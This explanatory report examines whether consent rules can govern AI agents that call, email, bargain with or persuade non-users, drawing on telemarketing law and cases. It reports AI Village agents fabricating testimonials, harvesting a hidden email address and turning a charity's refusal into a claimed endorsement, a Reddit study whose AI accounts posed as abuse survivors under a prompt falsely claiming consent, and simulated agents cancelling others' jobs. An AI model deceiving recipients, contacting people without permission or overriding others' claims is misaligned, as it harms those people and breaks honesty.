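# Whether consent can govern AI agents that contact or act on people at scale

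## What does it mean to govern AI agents by consent?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as calling, writing, buying or bargaining, with little step-by-step direction. An agent can call local plumbers, for example, rather than just list them as a chatbot would. Several large companies now sell agents to the general public, and many of the people those agents deal with never signed up for the service. Governing agents by consent means making what an agent may do to a person depend on whether that person has agreed to it.

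More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). In December 2026 OpenAI opened its rival agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month instead of $100, and to Europe for the first time, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

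Some of these agents make phone calls. Muse calls restaurants, insurers, cable companies and other American businesses for paying subscribers. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI, calls businesses and also private individuals who have consented, as Keverenge noted in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (2026).

Suppose a woman with a leaking pipe tells her AI assistant to find a plumber by Friday. The assistant phones twenty plumbers, bargains over the price, and texts a neighbour for a recommendation. The woman is the user, the person whose instructions the agent acts on. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, would call her the principal. The plumbers and the neighbour are recipients, people other than the user whom the agent contacts, bargains with or tries to persuade.

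The provider is the company that builds or runs the assistant, and it may have interests of its own. Meta, for example, depends on advertising revenue, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company promised at Muse's launch to keep conversations separate from its advertising business. Treating the provider as one company is also a simplification. A workshop of thirty experts concluded that a single agent may combine a model, plug-ins and outside services from several firms, which makes it hard to tell who controlled a given decision (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*).

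An AI agent may contact people, bargain with them or try to persuade them, and agreeing to one of these does not necessarily mean agreeing to the others. Contact takes attention, since a call can interrupt a plumber's work. Bargaining settles terms, so money is at stake. Persuasion aims to change what someone believes or chooses, as when the agent mentions a cheaper quote to get the price down. All three can happen in one call. A plumber who advertises a phone number has clearly invited calls about work, but it is much less clear that the advertisement also invites half an hour of haggling with a machine that doesn't tire.

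AI agents already negotiate on people's behalf. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes how Peter Yang, who makes videos about technology, had Grok Bot negotiate his Comcast internet bill. By Yang's account, the bot spent about 25 minutes on the phone, turned down three attempts to sell him extra services, used a competitor's offer as leverage, and got his approval before accepting the final terms. Yang put the saving at nearly $500 a year. The approval step protected Yang but not the other party to the call, which may not matter much for Comcast but matters more for a plumber who works alone.

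### What consent does, and when it counts

Consent permits an act that would otherwise wrong someone or break the law. Without the host's consent, for example, a dinner guest would be a trespasser. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this effect "moral magic". Solove (2023), in *Murky Consent*, applies the phrase to privacy law, where a person's agreement makes a wide range of data collection lawful. *Disconsents*, a *Columbia Law Review* article on consent across American law, finds the same effect in contracts, sexual relations, property and treaties.

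In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) distinguish consent that gives others access to something protected from consent that creates obligations between the parties. A plumber who agrees to talk to an AI assistant has given the first kind. If the plumber then offers to come on Friday at nine for $150 and the assistant agrees, the plumber is bound by those terms.

Consent is needed only if the act would be wrong without it. The woman could have texted her neighbour about plumbers herself without anyone's permission. A consent rule for agents therefore assumes that something about the agent (it is a machine, it can call twenty people as easily as one, a company stands behind it) gives people a right to refuse that they would not have against an ordinary caller. Someone who thinks the agent's call is simply the user's call will reject that assumption. Their objection is reasonable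 for one short call, but the case for requiring consent gets stronger as the number of calls grows.

Agreement counts as consent only if it meets certain conditions. Since the 1970s, medical ethics has required that the patient have the capacity to decide, adequate information and a voluntary choice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is more exact. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, people may withdraw their consent at any time, withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, and whoever relies on the consent must be able to prove it.

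Here is how those conditions would apply to the plumber:

- Free: the plumber can say no without suffering for it.
- Specific: a yes to a call about a leaking pipe does not cover a later call in which the provider advertises its own services.
- Informed: the plumber knows who is calling, for whom and why.
- Unambiguous: silence does not count, and neither does staying on the line out of politeness.
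- Revocable: a plumber who agreed to such calls in May can stop them in June, with no more trouble than it took to agree.

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, not phone calls as such, and it accepts several legal grounds besides consent, so a provider may not need consent even in Europe. Its conditions for valid consent are still a useful standard for judging other agreements. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, the contract for Grok Bot published on the software company's website, allows customers to call only "people who have agreed to hear from" them and makes each customer the "caller of record", solely responsible for obtaining that agreement. The same clause has every customer agree to receive calls from Grok Bot on behalf of other users, in an AI-generated voice if need be. This agreement is hard to call specific, since it identifies neither the callers nor the subjects of the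 calls, and not easy to call freely given, since it comes bundled with the assistant.

### What the law does with silence

Most people usually say nothing, so much depends on how a rule treats silence. An opt-out rule allows the act until the person objects. Under the US Do Not Call Registry, for example, telemarketers may call a number until its owner adds it to the list.

An opt-in rule forbids an AI agent from contacting or acting on a person until that person agrees. The US has such a rule for calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. IAPP's *How the FCC and FTC regulate AI-powered robocalls* explains that these calls generally need the recipient's prior express consent, which must be in writing for telemarketing. The recipient can revoke consent by any reasonable means.

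A non-waivable prohibition applies even if the person consents to what it forbids. American employers once commonly used contracts to make workers labour until they had paid off a debt, a practice called peonage. After the courts held that peonage violated the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, no worker's signature could make it lawful. Governing by consent means choosing an opt-out or opt-in rule instead, so that the individual decides.

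### Why asking each person runs into trouble

The best-known argument against relying on consent comes from data protection. Most privacy law relies on telling people what will happen to their data and letting them decide, an approach that Solove (2012) calls "privacy self-management" in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*. Solove thinks any system of regulation needs some of this, but argues that lawmakers expect it to do far more than it can.

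Part of the trouble with consent is how people decide. *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento* (2013), a Chilean law journal's translation of the article, collects the surveys. In one, 4.5% of respondents said they always read websites' privacy notices, and 14.1% said they often did. In another study, only 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out. It seems likelier that most of the others never got round to it than that they were content, and under an opt-out rule the bank may treat the two groups alike. Shorter notices are of limited help, because a notice simple enough for people to read leaves out the consequences they need to know about.

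The rest of the argument holds even for rational, well-informed people, and Solove considers it the more serious part. There are too many organisations for anyone to deal with each one separately. Harm often comes from information that different companies accumulate over years, though each piece seemed harmless when it was collected. A person who agrees today cannot know what others will later do with the data. People's choices may also be bad for society in aggregate, even when each choice suits the person who makes it.

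Agents can create a problem through numbers alone. Suppose a town has twenty plumbers, and a hundred households spring a leak in the same month. If each household phones three plumbers, the plumbers take 300 calls, or an average of fifteen each. If each household's assistant phones all twenty, they take 2,000 calls, or a hundred each, for the same hundred jobs. No user has done anything outrageous, and hardly any single call would be worth complaining about.

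Consent suits phone calls better than data collection in one way, because people notice the phone ringing and can hang up, but they rarely notice a company collecting their data. But asking for permission to contact people usually means contacting them, so the request itself causes a good part of the harm, whereas a request to collect data is only a nuisance compared with the collection. If the law made every assistant text each plumber before ringing, the plumbers in that town would get 2,000 texts, and then however many calls they had agreed to.

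This does not mean that the law should simply ban the calls, and Solove does not draw that conclusion about data either. His "consent dilemma" is that people's consent is often not meaningful, but paternalistic rules deny them the choice even more directly. Many uses of data bring benefits, and people may reasonably disagree about whether those benefits outweigh the harms. Plumbers may likewise disagree about the calls. Some would gladly talk to any machine that offers them a job, and under a ban they would lose that work, though they would also be spared the nuisance calls.

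Solove proposed that the law should accept that people can manage their privacy only selectively, pay more attention to later uses of data, and add more substantive rules. His tone has since hardened, and in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* he likens relying on individual rights to giving one person a dagger to fight an entire army.

In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), the American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that consent is most trustworthy when requests are rare, when people can easily imagine the harm that might follow, and when they have reason to take each request seriously. Where those conditions are missing, they expect people to give consent unwittingly, under pressure, or without the capacity to give it. Surgery meets the conditions well because few people have many operations, the possible harm is easy to imagine, and the patient has every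 reason to pay attention, whereas cookie banners on websites meet none of them.

On this account, consent should work for some of what agents do and fail for the rest. If a landlord's agent asks a tenant to renegotiate the lease, the tenant will probably think about it, because the request is rare and the stakes are obvious. The tenant will probably give less thought to the hundredth call of the month about a leaking pipe. The worry is that agents make frequent, trivial requests very easy to send, while answering them still takes people as much attention as before.

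### Five tests

The GDPR's conditions, Solove's argument, and Richards and Hartzog's account together suggest five questions to ask about any scheme that governs agents by consent.

1. Does the scheme ask the right person? Users of Grok must approve each call before it starts, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*. That is a sensible precaution, but it secures the agreement of the woman with the leak, and the phone that rings belongs to the plumber.

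2. Does that person understand the request? A caller that identifies itself as a virtual assistant has told the plumber something useful. The plumber still does not know that nineteen competitors are getting the same call, or how much the user would really pay. A human customer might keep quiet about both, so it is not obvious how much an agent ought to disclose.

3. Can they refuse? Anyone can hang up. A plumber who is short of work may not feel able to hang up on a possible customer, and then the freedom to refuse is worth little.

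4. Can they cope with the number of requests? One request is easy to judge and a hundred are not, even if the hundred are identical. Corren, in *The Consent Burden*, proposes a procedure for assessing the load that a regulation's demands for consent would put on people. Anyone drafting an opt-in rule for agents could use something of the kind, since a rule that looks protective for one call may be unbearable for a hundred.

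5. Does the agent obey the answer? Suppose the plumber tells the assistant never to ring again. Next week another household's assistant, from the same provider, has a leak to deal with. Under the Grok Bot terms the provider "may honor opt-out requests", at its sole discretion. The word "may" leaves the plumber with a preference and no assurance that anyone will act on it.

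## Whose consent is missing when an agent acts on someone other than its user?

Suppose a woman with a leak has her AI assistant call a plumber, who tells it never to ring again. She has a contract with the assistant's provider and decides what the assistant may do for her, but the plumber usually has no such contract. People can only give permission for what is theirs. She can let the assistant read her calendar and spend $150 of her money, but she cannot give it permission to take up the plumber's evening. Similarly, in agency law, a principal can pass on only the powers that the principal has. Her approval makes her answerable for the call, but it does not settle whether the plumber has a complaint.

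### The AI Village emails

The non-profit Sage runs a public experiment called AI Village, in which AI agents built on several companies' models pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer and email account. In autumn 2025, one of the goals was to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents then emailed charities to promote it. For another goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

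Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post on the project's own website, that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the emails also contained falsehoods. One agent wrote that many teachers were already using the puzzle game as a warm-up, and another supplied testimonials from teachers who did not exist.

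On 22 December 2025 the project gave ten agents the holiday goal of doing as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. That confirmation comes too late to be consent, because people can only say whether they liked an email after receiving it.

The agents mostly sent thank-you notes. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's page on that week, includes a day-by-day summary that was written by a Claude model and may contain errors. It records 35 emails from two agents on the first day, a running total of 157 "acts" by Christmas Day, and one confirmed warm reply, from a Canadian chair-caning business.

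One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how it happened. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which works even when people hide their email on their profile. About six minutes later, it had sent him six paragraphs of praise. The agent then confirmed that the email had been sent by checking that its "Sent" folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, but this check could not show whether anyone wanted the email.

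Pike replied in public, with a good deal of swearing. Dan Abramov, a software developer, wrote back that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'", and Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, answered with the single word "Stop". Rich Hickey, the creator of Clojure, published a sarcastic thank-you letter of his own to the "purveyors" of AI, *Thanks AI!*

On 26 December the project told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and soon afterwards it also told them to stay out of other people's projects on GitHub. The agents stopped, and within hours they had built a web form where people could ask them for help. But these were only instructions, and Willison pointed out that an agent with a web browser could open a new email account elsewhere.

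Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, defended the project in a reply that Willison published. He said the agents had email accounts so that the team could test how well they handled real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but conceded that the team should probably have changed the instruction sooner, when the agents began writing to charities. He is likely right about the time, since 157 people losing a minute each would add up to less than three hours. But Willison's objection was that nobody at the project had looked at the emails before strangers received them.

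### Unsolicited contact as ordinary life

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails from AI agents in September 2026. In one, an agent called Tenner wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It complained that websites block AIs whether or not they declare themselves, which rewards concealment. In the other, an agent described a survey of 257 discussion sites that require an application to join. Eight had hidden traps for AI in the form, and the agent wrote that it had not applied to any of the sites. A reader wondered whether a person was behind the emails, and Schneier acknowledged that this was possible.

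Schneier was fairly relaxed about getting emails from AI agents, and remarked in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* that many humans also write to him about random security problems. There is a good case that he is right. Students email professors they have never met, charities write to journalists, and new neighbours knock on the door. None of them ask permission first, and people would be lonelier if they had to. Some messages from agents may also be valuable. Damien Charlotin, commenting on Schneier's post, argued that an agent should sometimes contact outsiders, for example to blow the whistle or get legal advice.

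Some people enjoy dealing with agents, too. Larissa Schiavo, who wrote *PRIMARY HOPE*, saw a tweet about an event that the AI Village agents were organising and offered to help, partly because the whole thing was so silly. But everyone else who saw the tweet could scroll past it, whereas Pike had to open the email he received to find out what it was.

The defence works well for one message but less well for thousands, because ordinary social life relies on letters taking effort to write. If a letter takes half an hour to write and a minute to read, people will send few of them, and the reader can tell that the writer cared enough to spend the half hour. An agent's email takes its user no time but still takes the reader a minute. A person who had written 157 thank-you notes and got one kind reply would probably have given up, but the agents carried on until the project told them to stop.

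The same people are also likely to receive many of these emails. Schneier guessed that the text used to train AI models identifies him as someone to contact about security. If so, agents working for unconnected users will all choose him. One of his readers asked what happens when a thousand agents reach the same conclusion about the same researchers. At a minute each, a thousand emails would take nearly seventeen hours to read, even if each sender had sent only one. American lawmakers faced a similar problem when automatic dialling made telemarketing calls cheap.

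### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Recipients of the AI Village emails were at least told that an AI had written them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI models to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, without telling them they were arguing with an AI. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them.

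The researchers' own draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the design. Their AI-powered accounts commented on 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained for analysis after the researchers dropped those that had since disappeared. They assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- Generic: the model saw only the post.
- Personalization: a second model also read the poster's last 100 posts and comments, and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
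- Community aligned: the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The system drafted sixteen replies to each post, and another model picked the best. By the researchers' count, the AI comments received deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In some, the AI posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, or a worker at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for guessing people's characteristics, which stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The users had done neither, and whoever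 wrote the prompt evidently thought that claiming consent would affect the model's response.

People on the forum ask strangers to change their minds, so the researchers could argue that the posters had more or less consented. But the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, so the posters had invited arguments only from people. Asking for counterarguments is also hardly the same as asking someone to study your posting history and invent a rape victim.

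The university's ethics committee had looked at the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The draft nevertheless states that the committee approved the study. The forum's moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, allege that the researchers later switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

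It is unclear who was responsible for the study. The university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the study only afterwards, so it considered the researchers responsible. Yet it had given the principal investigator a formal warning. It had also defended the work at first, calling the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress in a reply to the moderators that appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

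The researchers' main defence was that telling people would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that "it is not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects", as Willison quoted them, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. The researchers have a point, since a downloaded copy cannot show whether a living person changes their mind. But they could have asked the moderators, who had helped with other studies. The importance of the findings is also open to doubt. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, says the study did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts.

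Reddit banned the accounts. Its top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The university said the decision was the researchers' own, though Reddit had already threatened legal action.

#### Why research needs consent and advertising does not

If a company had used the same accounts to sell home security, no ethics committee would have been involved. This seems odd, because the person reading the comment is in the same position either way.

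The usual explanation is that research subjects do something for other people's benefit. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons for *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service, so people have to know the risks even when these are low. But US federal rules let a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare. It matters that someone other than the researcher decides, because a researcher who wants the data is badly placed to judge whether the risk is small. The University of Lucerne likewise requires a review beforehand when a project puts mental stress on people, according to its *Ethics Board* page.

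Advertisers get more freedom because people who read an advertisement know that the company wants their money and can discount its claims. The law therefore concentrates on lies (EU law, for instance, bans traders from posing as consumers) and mostly permits honest persuasion. This makes sense for a billboard, but less sense for an agent that reads a person's last hundred posts and adapts its pitch to them, even if the agent never lies.

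The law's distinction can also produce strange results. Facebook drew heavy criticism in 2014 for altering thousands of people's news feeds to see how this affected their moods, but it constantly arranges feeds for commercial reasons without needing approval from a review board.

### When permission passes through several agents

Suppose the plumber has agreed to only one call, about the leak, after five o'clock. The woman's assistant passes the job to a scheduling agent, which passes it to a calling agent. Jenkins and colleagues noted that an instruction can set off a long series of actions by different systems, and that it gets harder at each step to work out who was responsible. It may also get harder to work out what the plumber agreed to.

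The model that Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes is about this problem. Consent chain degradation means that a person's consent becomes less specific, less valid and less suited to the circumstances as agents hand it on. In symbols:

C_i = f_i(C_{i−1}, δ_i, ε_i)

Here C_i is the consent that remains after handoff i, and f_i is what the agent at that step does with the consent it received. The drift δ_i is the gap between what one agent meant and what the next understood, and ε_i covers changes in circumstances since the person agreed. Haklidir offers the equation as notation for thinking about the problem, not as something to compute.

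The model is about robots, and Haklidir's main example is a hospital patient who agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The nurse robot asks a pharmacy robot to deliver medicine, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to administer it. Three hours have passed, and the bedside robot knows nothing of what the patient originally said. Haklidir scores the risk from 0 to 1 as a weighted sum of how irreversible the act is (0.6), how much of the consent's eight-hour life has gone (0.375), how long the chain is (0.6) and how vague the consent was (0.3). Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, so the patient's case comes to:

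0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

The threshold in the example is 0.45, so the robots must ask the patient again. Moving a pillow scores only 0.215, so it can go ahead. The weights and the threshold are Haklidir's own choices, and nobody has calibrated them yet.

The plumber's conditions are more likely to be lost in a long chain of handoffs. As a hypothetical example, if each handoff preserves them with probability 0.95, the chance that they survive five handoffs is about 77%. At 0.90 per handoff, it falls to 59%, and keeping it at 95% would require each handoff to succeed about 99% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. An agent that checked the plumber's own words would do better.

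In a worse case, agents in AI Village turned a refusal into an endorsement. The charity Heifer International turned down the benefits tool in separate replies to two agents. One of them, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Dozens of emails later, the Opus 4.1 agent was telling other charities that Heifer was "deploying" it globally. When Tekofsky checked the Opus agent's notes, they still contained the refusal.

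That is a problem for the most popular remedy, which is to keep better records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reviews several proposals for preserving the whole chain, narrowing the permission at each step, tying it to one task and leaving evidence for an audit. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds the option of limiting the chain's length. In the illustration above, a limit of two handoffs would keep the plumber's conditions intact 90% of the time. Haklidir would go further and forbid agents to pass consent on unless the person has expressly allowed it.

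These would all help, but they are mainly designed to stop agents from exceeding what the user authorised. The plumber is not the user, and may not know the chain exists. If the plumber changes their mind, someone has to tell every agent still acting on the old answer, and Haklidir's framework does not yet cover withdrawal.

### When nobody contacts the people affected

Agents can also affect people without contacting them. If the woman's assistant books the plumber's last free hour on Friday, someone else with a leak has to wait until Monday. Nobody would say she needed that person's consent. The problem arises when everyone has an agent and all the agents try to book the same hour.

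In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when people's agents compete for something scarce. They built 77 simulated scenarios in four settings and ran up to five AI models in each. They compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, except in the last row, which covers all the models tested.

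| Setting | What people share | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget | 64% of the best possible result | 30% |
| Software release | Machines that test code | 92% of the best possible result | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84% of urgent cases resolved | 71% |
| Personal assistants | A food order or a booking | Kept a user's special request about twice as often as separate agents | |

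The clinic is the clearest case of people being affected without being asked. Its calendar is full, so an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone with a routine appointment. The experiment counts a case as resolved if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the other patient gets a new one, whether or not the other patient minds.

In the computing setting, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The budget was too small for everyone's jobs, so some had to be cut, and an agent that waited for an owner to agree might have waited a long time. Paliskara and colleagues still consider the behaviour undesirable. But requiring consent from every affected person would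 give each of them a veto, which could leave the group with less.

Letting agents message each other did not reliably solve the problem. In the clinic, separate agents running on Opus 5 did better when they could not message each other. In the personal assistant setting, one person had a special request, which in some scenarios concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view when ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, agents honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this block.

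These results come from simulations in which another AI model judged whether a job's owner had agreed, and its judgements weren't checked against human ones. The result still seems plausible. It also suggests that the remedy should come from whoever runs the clinic's calendar or the ordering platform, because they can set rules for all the agents at once. It is harder to say who would set those rules where nobody runs the shared space, as with the plumbers in a town.

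Agents can cause this kind of harm without competing. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a route-choice experiment in which agents given the same warning avoided the same road, and everyone's trips took longer. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. This is probably because copies of one model respond to the same news in the same way, whereas people differ. Asking the other drivers for consent would not have helped, because no single agent's choice of road harmed them noticeably.

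## Have consent rules reduced unwanted calls and messages?

Telemarketing is the closest precedent for AI agents that contact people at scale. When automatic diallers made sales calls cheap, lawmakers in many countries made the calls depend on consent. On the whole, these rules have worked on companies that can be traced and have money to lose, but have done much less to stop other callers.

### The American rules

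The American opt-in rule for calls in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991. Except in emergencies, the rule covers all such calls to mobile phones, not only sales calls. A similar rule with more exceptions covers home landlines. The recipient of an unlawful call can sue for $500, or for up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, writes the detailed rules.

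A salesman who dials by hand and speaks in his own voice faces looser rules, and may call any household that has not joined the Do Not Call Registry. This distinction made sense in 1991, when a person in a call centre could hold only one conversation at a time and a machine could only play a recording.

For a while, it was unclear how consent rules applied to AI agents that hold conversations. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. On 8 February, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. An AI agent that calls a plumber's mobile therefore needs the same consent as a recording would.

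In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to ask specifically for consent to AI-generated calls and to disclose during the call that they were using AI. It has not finished that rulemaking. This matters because someone who agreed in 2022 to "automated calls" from a lender probably expected a recorded reminder that a payment was due, not a machine that would argue with them about it.

### How one click became thousands of permissions

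American companies that want to make automated sales calls can buy consent from lead sellers. A lead seller runs a website that offers, say, to compare insurance quotes. The visitor fills in a form and ticks a box agreeing to calls from the site's "marketing partners", and the site sells the phone number along with the consent. In one case the FCC investigated, the partners appeared only on a linked page that listed 5,329 companies.

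This can happen even if nobody lied or lost a record. Every company on the list can prove that the visitor ticked the box, but the visitor had no idea what the box meant and would have needed most of a day to read the names.

In December 2023 the FCC adopted a rule requiring a person to consent to each seller separately, and requiring the calls to relate to the website where the person gave consent. Comparison sites objected that people who ask for quotes usually want several, and that small firms depend on bought leads. A trade group, the Insurance Marketing Coalition, sued. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the rule on 24 January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect, and the FCC removed it from its regulations that September.

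The court reasoned that Congress had asked for "prior express consent" in the ordinary sense of those words, and that the FCC could not demand more. That reasoning holds in some cases. A woman who announces that any plumber in town may call her has consented to calls from all of them. But it seems unlikely that anyone has ever wanted to hear from 5,329 companies about car insurance.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, loosened the rules again in February 2026. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*, a customer had given a pest control company his mobile number, and the company used prerecorded calls to schedule inspections when his plan came up for renewal. The FCC had required written consent for prerecorded telemarketing calls since 2013. The court held that the TCPA requires only express consent, which people can give orally. It did not have to follow the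 FCC because the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that courts may interpret the TCPA for themselves.

AI agents are fairly well suited to obtaining oral consent. An agent can ask near the end of a friendly call whether it may call again with offers, and someone who says "sure" just to get off the phone may have consented. The best evidence of what they agreed to will probably be the company's own recording. The same Supreme Court decision also allows a judge to reject the FCC's ruling on AI voices, although it would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice is not artificial.

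The FCC adopted a "revoke all" rule for withdrawing consent. If a person replied "stop" to one kind of automated message, the company would have to stop all automated calls and texts to them that require consent. Banks and other large firms objected that their departments run separate systems, and that customers tired of one kind of message might lose others they wanted. The FCC postponed the rule to April 2026 and then to 31 January 2027.

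### The European rules

Article 13 of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive also treats automated calls differently from live ones. Companies need prior consent to market by automated calling machine, fax or email, but they may email existing customers about similar products if those customers can easily object. For live calls, each country chooses between opt-in and opt-out. Germany has required consent since 2009. France kept an opt-out rule until August 2026, and the law firm CMS's *Prospection commerciale et RGPD* notes that the French rules still differ by channel.

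Britain kept the same scheme after leaving the EU. Automated marketing calls need consent, but a human caller may ring anyone who has neither objected nor joined the Telephone Preference Service, the British equivalent of the Do Not Call Registry. The rules are stricter for calls about pensions and compensation claims. The regulations define an automated call as one from a system that dials a series of numbers on stored instructions and transmits sounds that are not live speech. An AI agent seems to fit that definition, even if the drafters had recorded messages in mind.

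### What a plumber is protected from

Suppose two AI agents are trying to reach the same plumber, one for a woman who wants to hire him to fix a leak and the other for a company that wants to sell him booking software.

The European rules don't apply to the woman's assistant, because they cover only direct marketing and she is a buyer. In the US, a call to the plumber's mobile that uses an AI voice needs his consent, whatever its purpose. But the FCC has long treated people who give out their number as inviting calls related to the reason they gave it, so a plumber who advertises a mobile number has probably agreed to calls about leaks. The FCC did not have in mind whether that agreement would extend to calls from twenty machines collecting quotes.

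The software company faces more rules, and they depend heavily on how its agent gets in touch.

| How the selling agent reaches the plumber | US federal law | UK law, if he is a sole trader |
|---|---|---|
| AI voice call to his mobile | Opt-in | Opt-in |
| AI voice call to his business landline | No consent rule | Opt-in |
| Text to a number found in a directory | Opt-out at most | Opt-in |
| Email | Opt-out | Opt-in |
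| Direct message on social media | Mainly the platform's own rules | Opt-in |
| Public comment on his page, or the chat window on his website | Mainly the platform's own rules | No specific consent rule |

In the United States, the TCPA restricts texts sent with automatic diallers. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a dialler counts as automatic only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. An AI agent that looks up plumbers in a directory does not use one, so this restriction does not cover it, even if it texts a thousand of them in a morning.

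The plumber also loses British protection for email if they trade as a limited company. French rules are looser still for people at work. According to Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, the French data protection authority accepts marketing emails without prior consent if they are relevant to the recipient's job, as software for plumbers is to a plumber, and offer a clear right to object.

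The strictest rules apply to voice calls, so an agent that writes as well as it speaks can avoid them by sending written messages instead. Many messages also aren't marketing. For example, an AI Village agent sent Rob Pike an email of praise that advertised nothing, so marketing rules would probably not have stopped it.

### A petition to exempt political calls

On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, asked the FCC to let political callers use prerecorded or AI-generated voices in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that the group proposed limits on the number of calls and a way for people to opt out.

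There is a reasonable case for letting political groups make AI voice calls to mobiles without consent. They can already play recordings to home landlines without consent, up to three times in thirty days, if they let people opt out. Most Americans have given up their landlines, so that exemption reaches fewer voters every year. Volunteers can already dial the same mobiles by hand without consent. An AI voice could also answer voters' questions, which a recording can't, and a little-known candidate could afford one more easily than staff to make the calls. American courts also protect political speech more strongly than any other kind.

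Opponents worry about volume and deception. Anna Gomez, a Democratic member of the FCC, urged the agency to refuse the petition (Shepardson, *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*, Reuters, 2026) and warned of a "tsunami of robocalls" (Schenck, *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition*, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center says callers could imitate recognisable voices to spread misinformation (Rouzer, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, 2026). Common Cause, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also oppose the petition.

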